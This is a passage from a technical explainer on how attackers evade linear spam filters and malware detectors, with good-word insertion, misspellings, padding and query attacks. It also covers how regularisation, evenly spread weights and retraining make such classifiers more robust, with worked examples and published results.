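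Pajola and Conti demonstrated this for invisible characters using VaderSentiment, a program that scores how negative a text is. Inserting the characters into 1,094 hateful sentences lowered the median negativity score from 0.35 to 0, and deleting them restored the original distribution of scores.

Ordinary misspellings are harder to reverse. A rule that replaces 4 with "a" to turn "che4p" into "cheap" would also alter "4 pm", and a spell checker has to guess which word "chep" stands for. Some invisible characters also have legitimate uses, such as separating letters that would otherwise join. Inserted words and synonyms are already in standard form, so normalisation does not change them.

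A defender can also treat the disguise as evidence. Wittel and Wu observe in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* that most of the text produced by evasion methods is unique to spam. Once the operator has labelled some messages containing "che4p" as spam, retraining can give that spelling a large positive weight.

### Finding the minimum edit count

For a linear classifier with binary features, a short calculation gives the minimum edit count of a spam message:

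1. List the permitted edits that lower the score. Removing a word with a positive weight w lowers it by w. Adding an absent word with a negative weight lowers it by the size of that weight.
2. Rank the edits from the largest reduction to the smallest.
3. Apply them in that order until the score falls below zero. The number applied is the minimum edit count. If the list runs out first, no permitted combination of edits works.

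The result is exact when each edit changes one feature and does not alter the effect of the other edits. In that case, no set of k edits can lower the score by more than the first k edits on the list.

On the six-word filter, "free winner click" scores 2.5. Removing "free" lowers the score to 1.3, removing "winner" lowers it to 0.3, and adding "meeting" lowers it to −0.6. The minimum edit count is three. A sender who can only insert words fails, because adding "meeting", "agenda" and "thanks" lowers the score by only 2.0, to 0.5.

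*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* measures a classifier's security by averaging this count over all spam messages, and calls the average the hardness of evasion. Biggio and colleagues use the same ranking in their simulated attacks but stop after a fixed number of changes. They modify the feature vectors directly, without producing emails, so the simulation does not check whether each vector corresponds to a readable message.

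A filter with a real vocabulary lacks the six-word filter's protection against insertion. In Lowd and Meek's filters, adding a thousand words of average negative weight would lower the score by about 20, while the median blocked spam message was only 1 above the threshold. An attacker can also choose words with much more negative weights than average. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that adding the most negative words to every spam message completely defeated one filter with seven words and another with four.

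Some of these words have large weights only by chance. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) analyses words that carry no information about the class. Their estimated weights still differ from zero because the training set is finite, and these weights roughly follow a bell curve. The more such words there are, the further the most extreme weight tends to be from zero. Under this model, the largest of 100 independent weights has an even chance of exceeding about 2.5 standard deviations, and for 10,000 weights the figure is about 3.8. The number of insertions an attacker needs is roughly the required change in score divided by the largest weight, so it tends to fall as the number of uninformative words grows.

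Shrinking the vocabulary does not reliably make a classifier harder to evade. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* notes that a smaller vocabulary may leave accuracy on unmodified mail unchanged while allowing an attacker to succeed with fewer edits. A smaller vocabulary contains fewer good words, but the classifier must also rely on fewer features, so each may matter more.

If the features are word counts, an attacker can lower the score further by repeating the same good word. Adding "meeting" three times to "free winner click" lowers the score by 2.7, to −0.2, so insertion alone now works with the same six weights. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) describes the equivalent attack on a linear detector of malicious PDF files, in which the attacker keeps increasing the count of a single keyword until it reaches the permitted maximum.

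With bigrams, the simple ranking is no longer exact. Removing either "free" or "winner" eliminates the bigram "free winner", but its weight is subtracted from the score only once, so removing both words does not reduce the score by the sum of the two separate reductions. An exact answer requires searching over combinations of edits. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) represents attacks as searches through a graph of possible edits. It lists five earlier attacks on text, which used methods such as hill climbing (choosing the edit that looks best at each step), and none guaranteed finding the smallest change that would work. If such an attack evades the classifier with a given number of edits, fewer might still be enough.

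### Dilution under length normalisation

Scaling every message vector to length one gives the attacker another option. Take a message of nine different words, each with weight 0.9, and a classifier with b = −2. Before scaling, each word has an entry of 1. The vector's length is √9 = 3, so scaling reduces each entry to 1/3, and the score is

9 × 0.9 × 1/3 − 2 = 0.7.

The sender now adds 16 different words from the vocabulary, all with zero weight. The vector's length before scaling rises to √25 = 5, each entry becomes 1/5, and the score is

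9 × 0.9 × 1/5 − 2 = −0.38.

The message passes the filter although it still contains all nine spam words and no word with a negative weight. Eight added words would have been enough, since 8.1/√17 is about 1.96, which puts the score just below zero. Without length normalisation, zero-weight words would have no effect.

The bias b makes this attack possible. Adding neutral words shrinks the contribution of the spam words towards zero but leaves b unchanged, so the score approaches b. If b is negative, enough padding eventually makes the score negative too. If b is zero, the score gets smaller but stays positive, so neutral padding can never flip the label. If b is positive, an extremely diluted message is still labelled spam.

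With TF-IDF features, rare neutral words dilute far more than common ones. In the earlier example, a word found in 1% of training messages had a factor of 4.6, and a word found in half of them had 0.7. The vector's length depends on squared entries, so one of the rare words adds as much to the squared length as about 44 of the common ones. Padding words must still be in the vocabulary, because unknown words have no entry and do not affect the length.

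Length normalisation also changes how word edits relate to distance. The 16 insertions alter all 25 nonzero entries and move the scaled vector by an L2 distance of about 0.89, compared with √16 = 4 without scaling. The effect of one edit also depends on the length of the message. With equal entries, replacing one of nine words moves the vector by 0.47, but replacing one of 100 words moves it by only 0.14. The minimum edit count therefore can't be determined from distance alone, and the simple ranking fails because each insertion rescales every other word's contribution.

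Wittel and Wu tested padding on working filters. They added random words to a very short spam message, making 1,000 versions at each length. With 100 common English words added, the filter SpamBayes labelled 943 versions legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. With 100 words drawn from a dictionary, it labelled none legitimate but was unsure about 978. Another filter, CRM114, caught every version, and common words generally raised its spam score. Common words may be evidence of legitimate mail as well as diluting the original message, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of dilution. Wittel and Wu attribute the SpamBayes result to the messages having many good features and relatively few bad ones.

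### Keeping the message useful

The vector with the lowest score may not correspond to any message that a spammer would want to send. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out four constraints on a practical attack:

- The attacker must be able to make the edit.
- The result must keep the meaning or function of the original.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
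- It must survive preprocessing, such as the normalisation of text.

Satisfying these constraints may require further changes, which the paper calls side-effect features. Its examples come from software, but the same thing happens in text. A sender who wants to add "meeting" without raising suspicion might write "see you at the meeting", which also adds "see", "you", "at" and "the". The weights of these extra words can help or hinder the attack. A bare list of good words avoids this problem but looks odd, and adding 16 words to a nine-word message nearly triples its length.

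The experimenter has to turn such constraints into rules. Salman and colleagues allowed changes only to the 500 most frequent spam keywords, and their character-level attacks altered at most one character per keyword. They also left web links, email addresses and phone numbers intact. A spammer needs the recipient to follow the link or call the number, so features based on them are likely to remain in the edited message.

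Even a strict requirement to preserve meaning can allow an attacker to change the features greatly. "Act now to claim your free prize" and "Respond today and collect a complimentary gift" make nearly the same offer but share no words. If all the words are in the vocabulary, the paraphrase changes 14 binary entries, or 26 with bigrams. After length normalisation, the two vectors are √2 apart, the maximum for unit vectors with no negative entries. By contrast, adding "not" to "you have won a prize" reverses the meaning but changes only one entry.

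Automatic synonym replacement usually changes less of the message. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) found that it had little effect on the tested filters' performance. Many of the words selected for replacement had no synonyms, so the attack changed only a few words per message. A person who rewrites the whole sentence can avoid that limitation, but even a complete paraphrase may fail. If earlier spam used "complimentary" and "gift" often enough, those words will also have positive weights, and the new message may score as high as the old one.

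## Why few-word edits call for a different margin from the one SVMs maximise

A linear SVM maximises the straight-line (L2) distance between the boundary and the nearest training message, but a spammer's effort depends on the number of words changed. With binary features, inserting or deleting k words produces a change with an L1 norm of k, an L2 norm of √k and an L-infinity norm of 1. Multiplying any of these norms by the corresponding dual norm of the weight vector gives an upper bound on how far the edits can move the score.

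### What k edits can do to the score

| Norm of the change | Size of k edits | Most the score can move | Edits ruled out for "free winner click" |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | k | k × the largest absolute weight | 2 |
| L2 | √k | √k × ‖w‖₂ | 1 |
| L-infinity | 1 | the sum of the absolute weights | 0 |

The last column applies the limits to the six-word filter, where "free winner click" scores 2.5. In the L2 norm, the message is 1.17 from the boundary. One edit has length 1 and two have length 1.41, so the L2 margin guarantees the label against only one edit. The largest weight is 1.2, so two edits can lower the score by at most 2.4, which isn't enough to change the label. The L-infinity limit is 5, twice the score, so it can't guarantee the label against even one edit. Changing the label actually takes three edits, so no guarantee could cover more than the two edits that the largest-weight limit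 covers here.

All three limits hold at once, so the lowest is the most informative. For small numbers of edits, the lowest is usually the one based on the largest weight, which is below the L2 limit when k is less than (‖w‖₂/‖w‖∞)². For the six-word filter, this squared ratio is 4.54/1.44, or about 3.2, so the L2 limit is the lower of the two from four edits onwards.

The L2 bound is loose for attacks that edit only a few words, because the worst-case L2 change alters every feature at once, while inserting or deleting one word changes the score only by that word's weight.

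### Equal margins, different edit counts

Suppose two classifiers each have 100 binary features and a weight vector of L2 length 1, and both give a certain spam message a score of 0.5. The message is then 0.5 from each boundary. If it is also the closest training message to each, the classifiers have the same L2 margin, and the SVM's criterion does not distinguish them.

In the first classifier, every weight has an absolute value of 0.1. Each edit lowers the score by at most 0.1, so it takes five edits to bring the score to zero and a sixth to cross the boundary.

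In the second classifier, one weight has an absolute value of 0.8 and the other 99 share the remaining squared length equally, so each is about 0.06 in absolute value. A single edit to the heavy feature takes the score from 0.5 to −0.3. The attacker can make that edit only if the feature is a spam word the message contains or a good word it lacks. Otherwise the attacker must change features with small weights, which takes nine edits, three more than against the first classifier. Concentrating the weights therefore makes some messages very easy to disguise and others harder.

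The L1 and L2 distances from a message to the boundary can differ more as the vocabulary grows. For n features, the largest absolute weight is between ‖w‖₂/√n and ‖w‖₂, and it equals the lower value only when all the absolute weights are equal. A message at L2 distance r from the boundary can therefore be at any L1 distance from r to r√n. The factor √n is 10 for 100 features and 100 for 10,000. For a filter with a realistic vocabulary, the L2 margin is a poor guide to how many word edits the filter withstands.

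### Penalising the largest weight

A classifier that resists few-word edits should maximise the margin in the L1 norm, which counts edits. As in a standard hard-margin SVM, every training message must score at least 1 on the correct side. The L1 distance from the closest message to the boundary is then 1/‖w‖∞, so training should minimise the largest absolute weight instead of the L2 norm. If no absolute weight has to exceed 0.2, an attacker must edit at least five words of any training message to bring it to the boundary.

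When the classes overlap, the corresponding SVM minimises

‖w‖∞ + C × (the sum of the hinge losses).

The robust-optimisation theorem of Xu and colleagues leads to the same L-infinity penalty, because the L1 norm measures sparse changes and its dual is the L-infinity norm.

A small example shows why this penalty spreads weight evenly. Suppose that "free", "winner" and "click" occur in spam more often than in legitimate mail by 80, 40 and 20 percentage points. To keep the arithmetic simple, replace the hinge loss with one requirement, that the average spam score exceed the average legitimate score by 1:

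0.8w₁ + 0.4w₂ + 0.2w₃ = 1.

The smallest weights that satisfy it depend on how the penalty measures "small".

| Penalty | free | winner | click |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| L-infinity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

An L1 penalty grows by the same amount for every unit of weight, so the solution with the smallest penalty puts all the weight on the most informative word. An L2 penalty grows more for each unit added to a word that already has a large weight, so it favours spreading the weight across words in proportion to how informative they are. An L-infinity penalty depends only on the largest weight. Raising a smaller weight to that level does not increase the penalty, and it allows the largest weight to be reduced.

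Misspelling "free" lowers a message's score by 1.25 with the L1 solution, which is more than the average difference between the classes. It takes two misspellings to lower the score by that much with the L-infinity solution.

Spreading weight this way has two drawbacks. A fourth word that is only one percentage point more common in spam would also get the full weight, about 0.71, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance in the training set. Nearly every word in the vocabulary may also end up with a nonzero weight, so the filter has to store and add up more numbers.

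### The octagonal compromise

Demontis, Russu and colleagues addressed this conflict in their paper on security and sparsity. A sparse classifier, one with many zero weights, is cheap to run on a phone or an embedded device, but an L1 penalty produces sparsity by concentrating the remaining weight. Their octagonal regulariser mixes the two penalties:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The name comes from the case of two features. The weight vectors whose L1 norm is at most 1 form a diamond, those whose L-infinity norm is at most 1 form a square, and a mixture of the two norms gives an octagon.

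In the three-word example, the penalty gives the L1 solution when ρ is below 0.5 and the L-infinity solution when it is above 0.8. Between those values, the best weights are 0.83 for "free", 0.83 for "winner" and zero for "click", the weakest word. This classifier is sparser than the L-infinity one, and its largest weight is smaller than that of the L1 or L2 classifier.

The paper compared five SVMs with different regularisers: L2, L1, L-infinity, the octagonal penalty and the elastic net, which combines the L1 norm with the squared L2 norm. The spam experiment used 500 training and 500 test emails from the TREC 2007 collection, described by 200 features. A second experiment used PDF files, some of them malicious, described by 114 features. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of each classifier, and the researchers measured performance as the number of changed features increased. They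 concluded that the octagonal regulariser can improve both security and sparsity in these applications.

The number of features limits how much a regulariser can achieve. For a given L2 distance, spreading the weight evenly can lengthen the L1 distance by a factor of at most √200, or about 14, in the spam experiment and about 11 in the PDF experiment. A full vocabulary allows the weight to be spread over more words, but it also contains many more words that are associated with spam only by chance, so the spam result does not show how the octagonal penalty would perform in a filter with tens of thousands of words.

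*Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* also matches the regulariser to the expected attack, and weights the two kinds of classification error differently. According to its abstract, this combination drastically improves the security of linear classifiers.

### Evening out the weights without a new penalty

Researchers recommended even weights before they derived that recommendation from dual norms. Globerson and Roweis warned against giving too much weight to any single feature, but considered regularisation that spreads weight evenly too generic to provide robustness tailored to a particular task. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, reasoned that a spammer can often guess which words have the largest weights, because they are the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail. Making the weights more even forces the spammer to change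 more words.

One of their methods, averaging, trains several linear classifiers on the same messages but gives each a random subset of the features. A classifier that can't use "free" has to rely on weaker evidence, so it gives weaker words larger weights than it would if "free" were available. Averaging the classifiers' weights produces a single linear classifier that takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

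Kolcz and Teo measured evenness with a function F(k), the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the k largest weights. Multiplying F(k) by the total absolute weight gives the most that k binary edits can move the score. For the six-word filter, F(1) is 1.2/5 = 0.24 and F(2) is 0.44. If all n weights are equal, F(k) is k/n.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, condensed this function into one number:

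E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))].

E is 1 for equal weights and 0 when only one weight is nonzero. The six-word filter has an E of 0.8. They recognised averaging as the random subspace method, a standard way of building groups of classifiers in which each classifier gets a subset of the features. They compared it with bagging, which gives each classifier a random resample of the training messages instead.

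The text filters used 20,000 words as features and were trained on 20,000 TREC 2007 emails, then tested on the next 20,000. The simulated attacker knew the filters' weights and changed the most useful features first.

- Bagging raised the SVM's evenness from 0.233 to as much as 0.274, and made both the SVM and a logistic regression filter more robust in every configuration.
- The random subspace method raised the SVM's evenness to as much as 0.251 but never made it more robust. It slightly helped logistic regression when the group contained at least ten classifiers.
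- Neither method had a noticeable cost on unmodified mail. On a measure with a maximum of 0.1, the single SVM scored 0.0993 and the groups of SVMs between 0.0992 and 0.0997.

Applying E to the two 100-feature classifiers makes the random subspace result less surprising. E is 1 for the classifier with equal weights and still about 0.89 for the one with a weight of 0.8, although a single edit can defeat the latter. E averages over every possible number of edits, but only the first few values of F(k) matter to an attacker who can make only a few edits. The ratio of the average absolute weight to the largest is a more relevant measure, and it is 1 for the first classifier and about 0.08 for the second.

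Biggio and colleagues also studied SpamAssassin, whose features are mostly hand-written tests. Its developers adjust the weights by hand because they don't consider automatically learned ones reliable enough. On the 549 tests that the experiment retained, these default weights had an evenness of 0.601, compared with 0.147 for an SVM trained on the same features. The default weights performed slightly worse than the SVM on unmodified mail (0.0974 against 0.0983) but withstood the full-knowledge attack much better. Nine of the tests report the output of SpamAssassin's own text classifier, and the SVM probably relied on them heavily. The random subspace method helped because some of the SVMs it combines were trained on few or none of the nine. A group of 20 SVMs, each with 30% of the features, reached an evenness of 0.434. Against attackers who changed many features, such groups were as robust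 as the hand-tuned weights, and sometimes more so.

The advantage depended on what the attacker knew. Biggio and colleagues repeated the test with an attacker whose ranking of the features was partly scrambled, and the ordinary SVM did about as well as the default weights. When the attacker chose features at random, the SVM did better. A random edit seldom hits one of a few heavily weighted features, so concentrating weight on them does less harm when the attacker can't identify them.

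### Bounded weights in a malware detector

Averaging has no explicit control over the largest weight. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, imposed that control directly. They defined a classifier's sensitivity as the fall in its score per unit of change, and showed that for K binary edits

sensitivity ≤ (the sum of the K largest absolute weights)/K ≤ ‖w‖∞.

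Sec-SVM, a secure variant of the SVM, keeps the ordinary soft-margin objective but requires every weight to stay between a lower and an upper bound. The bounds cap the largest weight, much as an L-infinity penalty would. They can differ between features, so a defender can set tighter limits on those that are easy to manipulate. In a spam filter, for example, the negative weights of good words could have a tighter limit than the positive weights of phone numbers and links, which the sender needs to keep.

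The test case was Drebin, a linear SVM that detects malicious Android apps from binary features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. These features have the same structure as a binary bag of words. The data contained 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. In each of ten runs, the researchers trained on 30,000 apps with the 10,000 most informative features. They chose the bounds by cross-validation, using a score that combined accuracy on unmodified apps with average performance under simulated attacks of increasing size.

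They then set each classifier to flag 1% of harmless apps and let an attacker with full knowledge modify the malicious ones. The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two feature changes, while the Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. The paper describes this as about a tenfold improvement, although the ratio is 7.5.

| Classifier | Average largest absolute weight | Changes that cut detection to 60% |
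|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | about 2.5 | 2 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.5 | 15 |

A group of 50 SVMs trained on random subsets of apps and features had a largest weight of about 1. Before any attack, the group detected the most malware, more than 96%, and the Sec-SVM detected slightly less than the ordinary SVM. Under attack, the group was less secure than the Sec-SVM.

The largest weight fell by a factor of five, while the number of changes rose by a larger factor. The largest weight limits the effect of each edit, but whether fifteen edits are enough depends on the fifteen largest usable weights and the app's starting score. The count also depends on which edits are available. The Sec-SVM's tuning gave larger weights to signs of malware than to signs of harmlessness, so the attack mostly removed features instead of adding them. Demontis and colleagues note that removing features from an app without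 breaking it is harder than adding them. Spammers can remove a word more easily, by misspelling it.

Evenly spread weights cannot help once the attacker makes enough changes. In another attack, Demontis and colleagues altered malicious apps to resemble harmless ones as closely as possible, and after many changes the two sets of feature vectors were nearly the same. No classifier that uses only those vectors can separate the two sets accurately. They attribute this weakness to the choice of features, which no training method can correct.

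### When even weights are the weakness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an example of the opposite case, in which an SVM spreads its weight over many weak features. The SVM classifies more than 99% of unmodified examples correctly, but fewer than 1% under attack.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 95%, and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 4/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.04, so each has the same sign as y only about 52% of the time. Their sum divided by √d has mean 4y and standard deviation 1, so it almost always has the same sign as y.

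The proof covers a soft-margin SVM with a weight vector of L2 norm 1 and a strong feature that is wrong at least 2.5% of the time.

1. *The weak features get equal weights.* They all have the same distribution, so swapping the weights of two of them leaves the expected loss unchanged. Averaging the original and swapped weights can't increase the expected hinge loss, because that loss is convex. If the two weights differed, averaging would also shorten the weight vector and lower the penalty, so unequal weights can't be optimal.

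2. *The combined feature gets most of the weight.* Suppose its weight were below 1/√2. The errors of the strong feature alone would then contribute more than 0.0004 to the expected hinge loss. A classifier that ignores the strong feature has an expected loss below 0.0004, so it would be better. The SVM therefore gives the combined feature a weight of at least 1/√2, and the combined feature determines nearly every decision.

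3. *Small changes to every feature reverse the combined feature.* An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 2η towards the wrong class changes the mean of the combined feature from 4y to −4y. The SVM now gets almost every example wrong.

With 10,000 weak features, the required shift is 0.08 per feature, which is small compared with their standard deviation of 1. Training against this attack replaces the ordinary hinge loss with the robust one derived earlier, which contains ε‖w‖₁ because L1 is the dual norm of L-infinity. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.04 to the average correct score but lets the attacker subtract 0.08. The robust classifier therefore gives the weak features zero weight and relies only on the strong one, which makes it 95% accurate with or without the attack.

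The loss of accuracy is unavoidable in this setting. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier, linear or not, with an error rate of δ on unmodified data has accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under the attack. For p = 95%, a classifier with 99% accuracy on unmodified data can have at most 19% under attack.

They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s, where the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the training images, training against the attack raised accuracy under attack from 14% to 76% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 98% to 94%. It also reduced the total absolute weight from 41.1 to 13.7. The published figures for test images appear to contain an error, because the robust classifier's accuracy is higher under attack (74.65%) than without it (70.05%), which is impossible when the attacker may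 leave an image unchanged.

### Why both results follow from duality

The Android experiment favours spreading weight and the construction favours concentrating it because the attackers have different budgets. Suppose the construction has 10,000 weak features. One simplified classifier gives each weak feature a weight of 0.01 and ignores the strong feature, and a second uses only the strong feature, with a weight of 1. An average example scores 4 on the first classifier, and a correctly classified example scores 1 on the second. Dividing each score by the appropriate dual norm gives the distance to the boundary.

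| Weights | L1 distance (sparse changes) | L2 distance | L-infinity distance (dense changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the weak features | 400 | 4 | 0.04 |
| All on the strong feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker who changes individual features by one unit each must alter 400 of them to bring the first classifier's score to zero, but only one for the second. An attacker who must change every feature by the same amount needs a change of 0.04 per feature against the first and one unit against the second. The first classifier looks more robust by L2 distance, even though it is weaker against these dense changes.

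A general inequality connects these distances. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖∞‖w‖₁. Dividing the squared score by both sides gives

(L1 distance) × (L-infinity distance) ≤ (L2 distance)².

For a given L2 distance, more protection against sparse changes therefore lowers the limit on protection against dense ones. Equality holds when all the nonzero weights have the same absolute value, as in both rows of the table. A classifier can also protect poorly against both kinds of change. The 100-feature classifier with one weight of 0.8 has an L1 distance of 0.625 and an L-infinity distance of about 0.07, so their product is far below the limit of 0.25.

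For a filter with binary word features, the relevant threat is sparse changes, which alter only a few features. This is less true if the filter normalises for message length, because padding a message then changes many feature values slightly. In the earlier dilution example, neutral padding flipped the label even though the nine spam words had equal weights.

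## How attackers find influential words without seeing the model

An attacker who can read a filter's weights can pick the words that lower the score most. Most spammers can't read the weights, so they have to guess, send test messages, or train their own model. The filter's linear score makes all three methods more useful.

### One word list for many messages

In a linear classifier with binary features, adding a new word to a message changes the score by that word's weight, regardless of the other words in the message. In the six-word filter, adding "meeting" lowers the score of any message that lacks it by 0.9. A spammer who discovers this on one message can add "meeting" to every later one, and the reductions from several good words add up. If a word's effect depended on the other words, a word that helped in one message might do nothing in another, so a list that worked once would be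 less reliable.

Bigrams and length normalisation weaken this property but do not remove it. A sender who appends the same block of words to every message creates the same new bigrams each time, except the one that joins the block to the original text.

A list of good words is also more useful to an attacker when more inboxes share the same weights. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) quotes the programmer Paul Graham's argument that the most effective good words are the names of a user's friends and terms from the user's work, which differ for each recipient and can't be guessed by spammers. That argument applies to personal filters, but Wittel and Wu point out that a filter shared by a whole organisation is an easier target.

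For their work on good-word attacks, Lowd and Meek trained shared filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled before May 2004. They pooled the messages because each user had labelled too few to train a personal filter. The test set was 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May. The roughly 290,000 features included header properties as well as words from the subject and body. Both filters, naive Bayes and logistic regression, blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek attribute part of that rate to users who mislabelled messages or disagreed about what counts as spam. When they tried 5%, the filters were easier to evade, because a stricter standard for blocking leaves the blocked spam closer to the threshold.

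They measured each attack by the number of added words needed to get half the blocked spam through. On their rescaled weights, any set of new words whose weights add up to −1 is enough. They estimated this number from the typical weight of the words on each list.

### Guessing from public text

Lowd and Meek tried three ways for a passive attacker, who gets no feedback from the filter, to choose words:

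- *Random dictionary words.* These backfired against both filters, since the average dictionary word had a positive weight. Spammers were already padding their messages with random words, so such words had become weak evidence of spam.
- *Frequent words.* The attacker takes the commonest words in ordinary English.
- *Words with a high frequency ratio.* The attacker ranks words by how much more often they occur in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam.

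The table gives the estimated number of words for the last two methods, with four sources of ordinary English.

| Source | Frequent words, naive Bayes | Frequent words, logistic regression | Frequency ratio, naive Bayes | Frequency ratio, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
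| Usenet messages | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Frequent words are a poor choice because many of them are frequent in spam too. The frequency ratio works much better and closely resembles how naive Bayes calculates its weights. An attacker with the filter's training data and settings could reproduce those weights exactly.

The best passive attacks needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against logistic regression, but these figures come from picking the best word source after seeing the results. An attacker without feedback can't tell which source to use, and the best source against one filter was the worst against the other. A spammer who chose Reuters news against logistic regression would have needed 735 words.

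Other tests of random words gave conflicting results. Graham-Cumming added them to a short spam message and got only 0.04% of the modified copies through POPFile. Wittel and Wu's padding had more effect on SpamBayes, and they needed about a quarter as many common words as dictionary words. Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that Wittel and Wu's test emails had very little header information, which most such filters use heavily. The effect of random padding evidently depends on the filter and the mail that trained it.

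### Finding good words with test messages

An active attacker sees how the filter labels test messages but learns little about a word from a label alone, because most messages are too far from the threshold for one word to change the label. Lowd and Meek therefore begin by finding a message close to the threshold.

The attacker turns a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time, first removing words that aren't in the spam message and then adding words that are. At some step the label changes. On the six-word filter, the attacker starts with "meeting agenda" and removes "meeting" and then "agenda", which leaves an empty message with a score of −0.5. If the first word added is "winner", the new message scores 0.5, so these last two messages differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

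The simpler attack, called First-N, adds each candidate word in turn to the message that is barely spam. If the label changes to legitimate, the word is good. Adding "meeting" or "agenda" to "winner" changes the label, but adding "thanks" does not, because its weight of −0.4 can't cancel a score of 0.5. The attack therefore finds only words that can change the label on their own. It stops when it has found enough of them.

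In the second attack, Best-N, the attacker looks for the strongest good words, using spam words to compare their weights. The attacker adds a spam word to the barely-spam message and then tries each good word again. A good word still makes the message legitimate only if it outweighs the added spam word by enough to cross the original gap. Each spam word splits the candidates into a stronger and a weaker group. If the stronger group is larger than the list the attacker wants, the attacker discards the weaker group. Otherwise, the attacker adds the whole stronger group to the list and continues searching the weaker group. The search ends when the list is complete or ten spam words in a row fail to narrow down the candidates.

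Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times against each filter, using 23,000 dictionary words as candidates. The figures below are the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam past the filter, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
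| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Sending many queries is easier to justify when the attacker can use the resulting word list many times. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million emails past a filter, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A spammer could also test fewer candidates, for instance only words with very high or very low frequency ratios.

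Denying the attacker feedback would stop both attacks. Graham-Cumming had earlier found a small set of effective words by sending 10,000 messages to one POPFile user, each with a hidden remote image that let him detect when the user opened the message. Blocking remote images defeats that method, but it doesn't help against a spammer who opens an account on the same mail service and looks in its spam folder. Lowd and Meek also considered making the filter deliberately inconsistent, but rejected the idea because an attacker can repeat each test and average the results, while the errors affect everyone's mail.

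### Why the more accurate filter was easier to query

Logistic regression let through less ordinary spam than naive Bayes, but after querying it, the attacker needed only about a third as many words to get spam past it as to get spam past naive Bayes. This was because logistic regression had more words with weights far from zero in either direction.

In the logistic regression filter, nine words with a total weight of −1 average −0.11 each, almost five times the filter's average negative weight. In naive Bayes, 29 words with the same total average −0.034, about 1.4 times that filter's average. Searching for the best words therefore helps an attacker much more against logistic regression. But these words are hard to find without queries, and the best passive list was slightly less effective against logistic regression than against naive Bayes.

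The training methods probably account for much of the difference. Naive Bayes estimates each word's weight separately, so words that usually occur together all count in full. A typical spam message therefore gets a large total score from many words, and any single word's weight is small compared with that total. Logistic regression fits the weights jointly, so it can avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly and give a large weight to a word that settles cases the other words leave unclear. This improves accuracy on ordinary mail but also gives the attacker a few very effective words.

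Lowd and Meek then reduced the variance of the Gaussian prior on the logistic regression weights from 0.1 to 0.01. Each attack needed 60% to 100% more words as a result. At those rates, the best list found would grow from nine words to between 14 and 18, still well below the 29 for naive Bayes. The attacks also needed more queries, but at most three times as many. They expected even smaller variances to make the filter more robust but less accurate on unmodified mail.

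The variance has a direct counterpart in an SVM. With variance σ², logistic regression minimises

½‖w‖₂² + σ² × (the sum of the logistic losses),

which is the soft-margin objective with σ² in place of C and the logistic loss in place of the hinge loss. The tighter prior corresponds to dividing C by ten. Shrinking every weight and the threshold by the same factor would not have changed the number of words an attacker needs, so the gain must come from a change in the weights relative to typical spam scores. A stronger L2 penalty tends to produce such a change by spreading weight over more words.

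### Retraining on attacked messages

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, frequent retraining. They used half of the test set for retraining and the other half for testing. To attack, they added random words from a list of 1,000 good words to each spam message until it passed. If 100 words were not enough, they kept the original message. They then duplicated the retraining half to give it more influence and added it to the original 500,000 messages.

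| Filter | List | Loss of blocked spam before retraining | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | First found | 62.52% | −0.02% |
| Naive Bayes | Best found | 87.22% | −1.38% |
| Logistic regression | First found | 99.76% | −0.30% |
| Logistic regression | Best found | 99.94% | 0.15% |

The losses are relative to the spam that the original filter blocked without an attack, so a negative figure means that the retrained filter blocked slightly more. Before retraining, the attack got nearly all the spam past logistic regression. After retraining, both filters did about as well against the attack as they had on unmodified spam, and they did slightly better than before on unmodified spam.

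Linearity helps the defender here because, once retraining raises the weight of an overused good word, that word loses its value to the attacker in every message.

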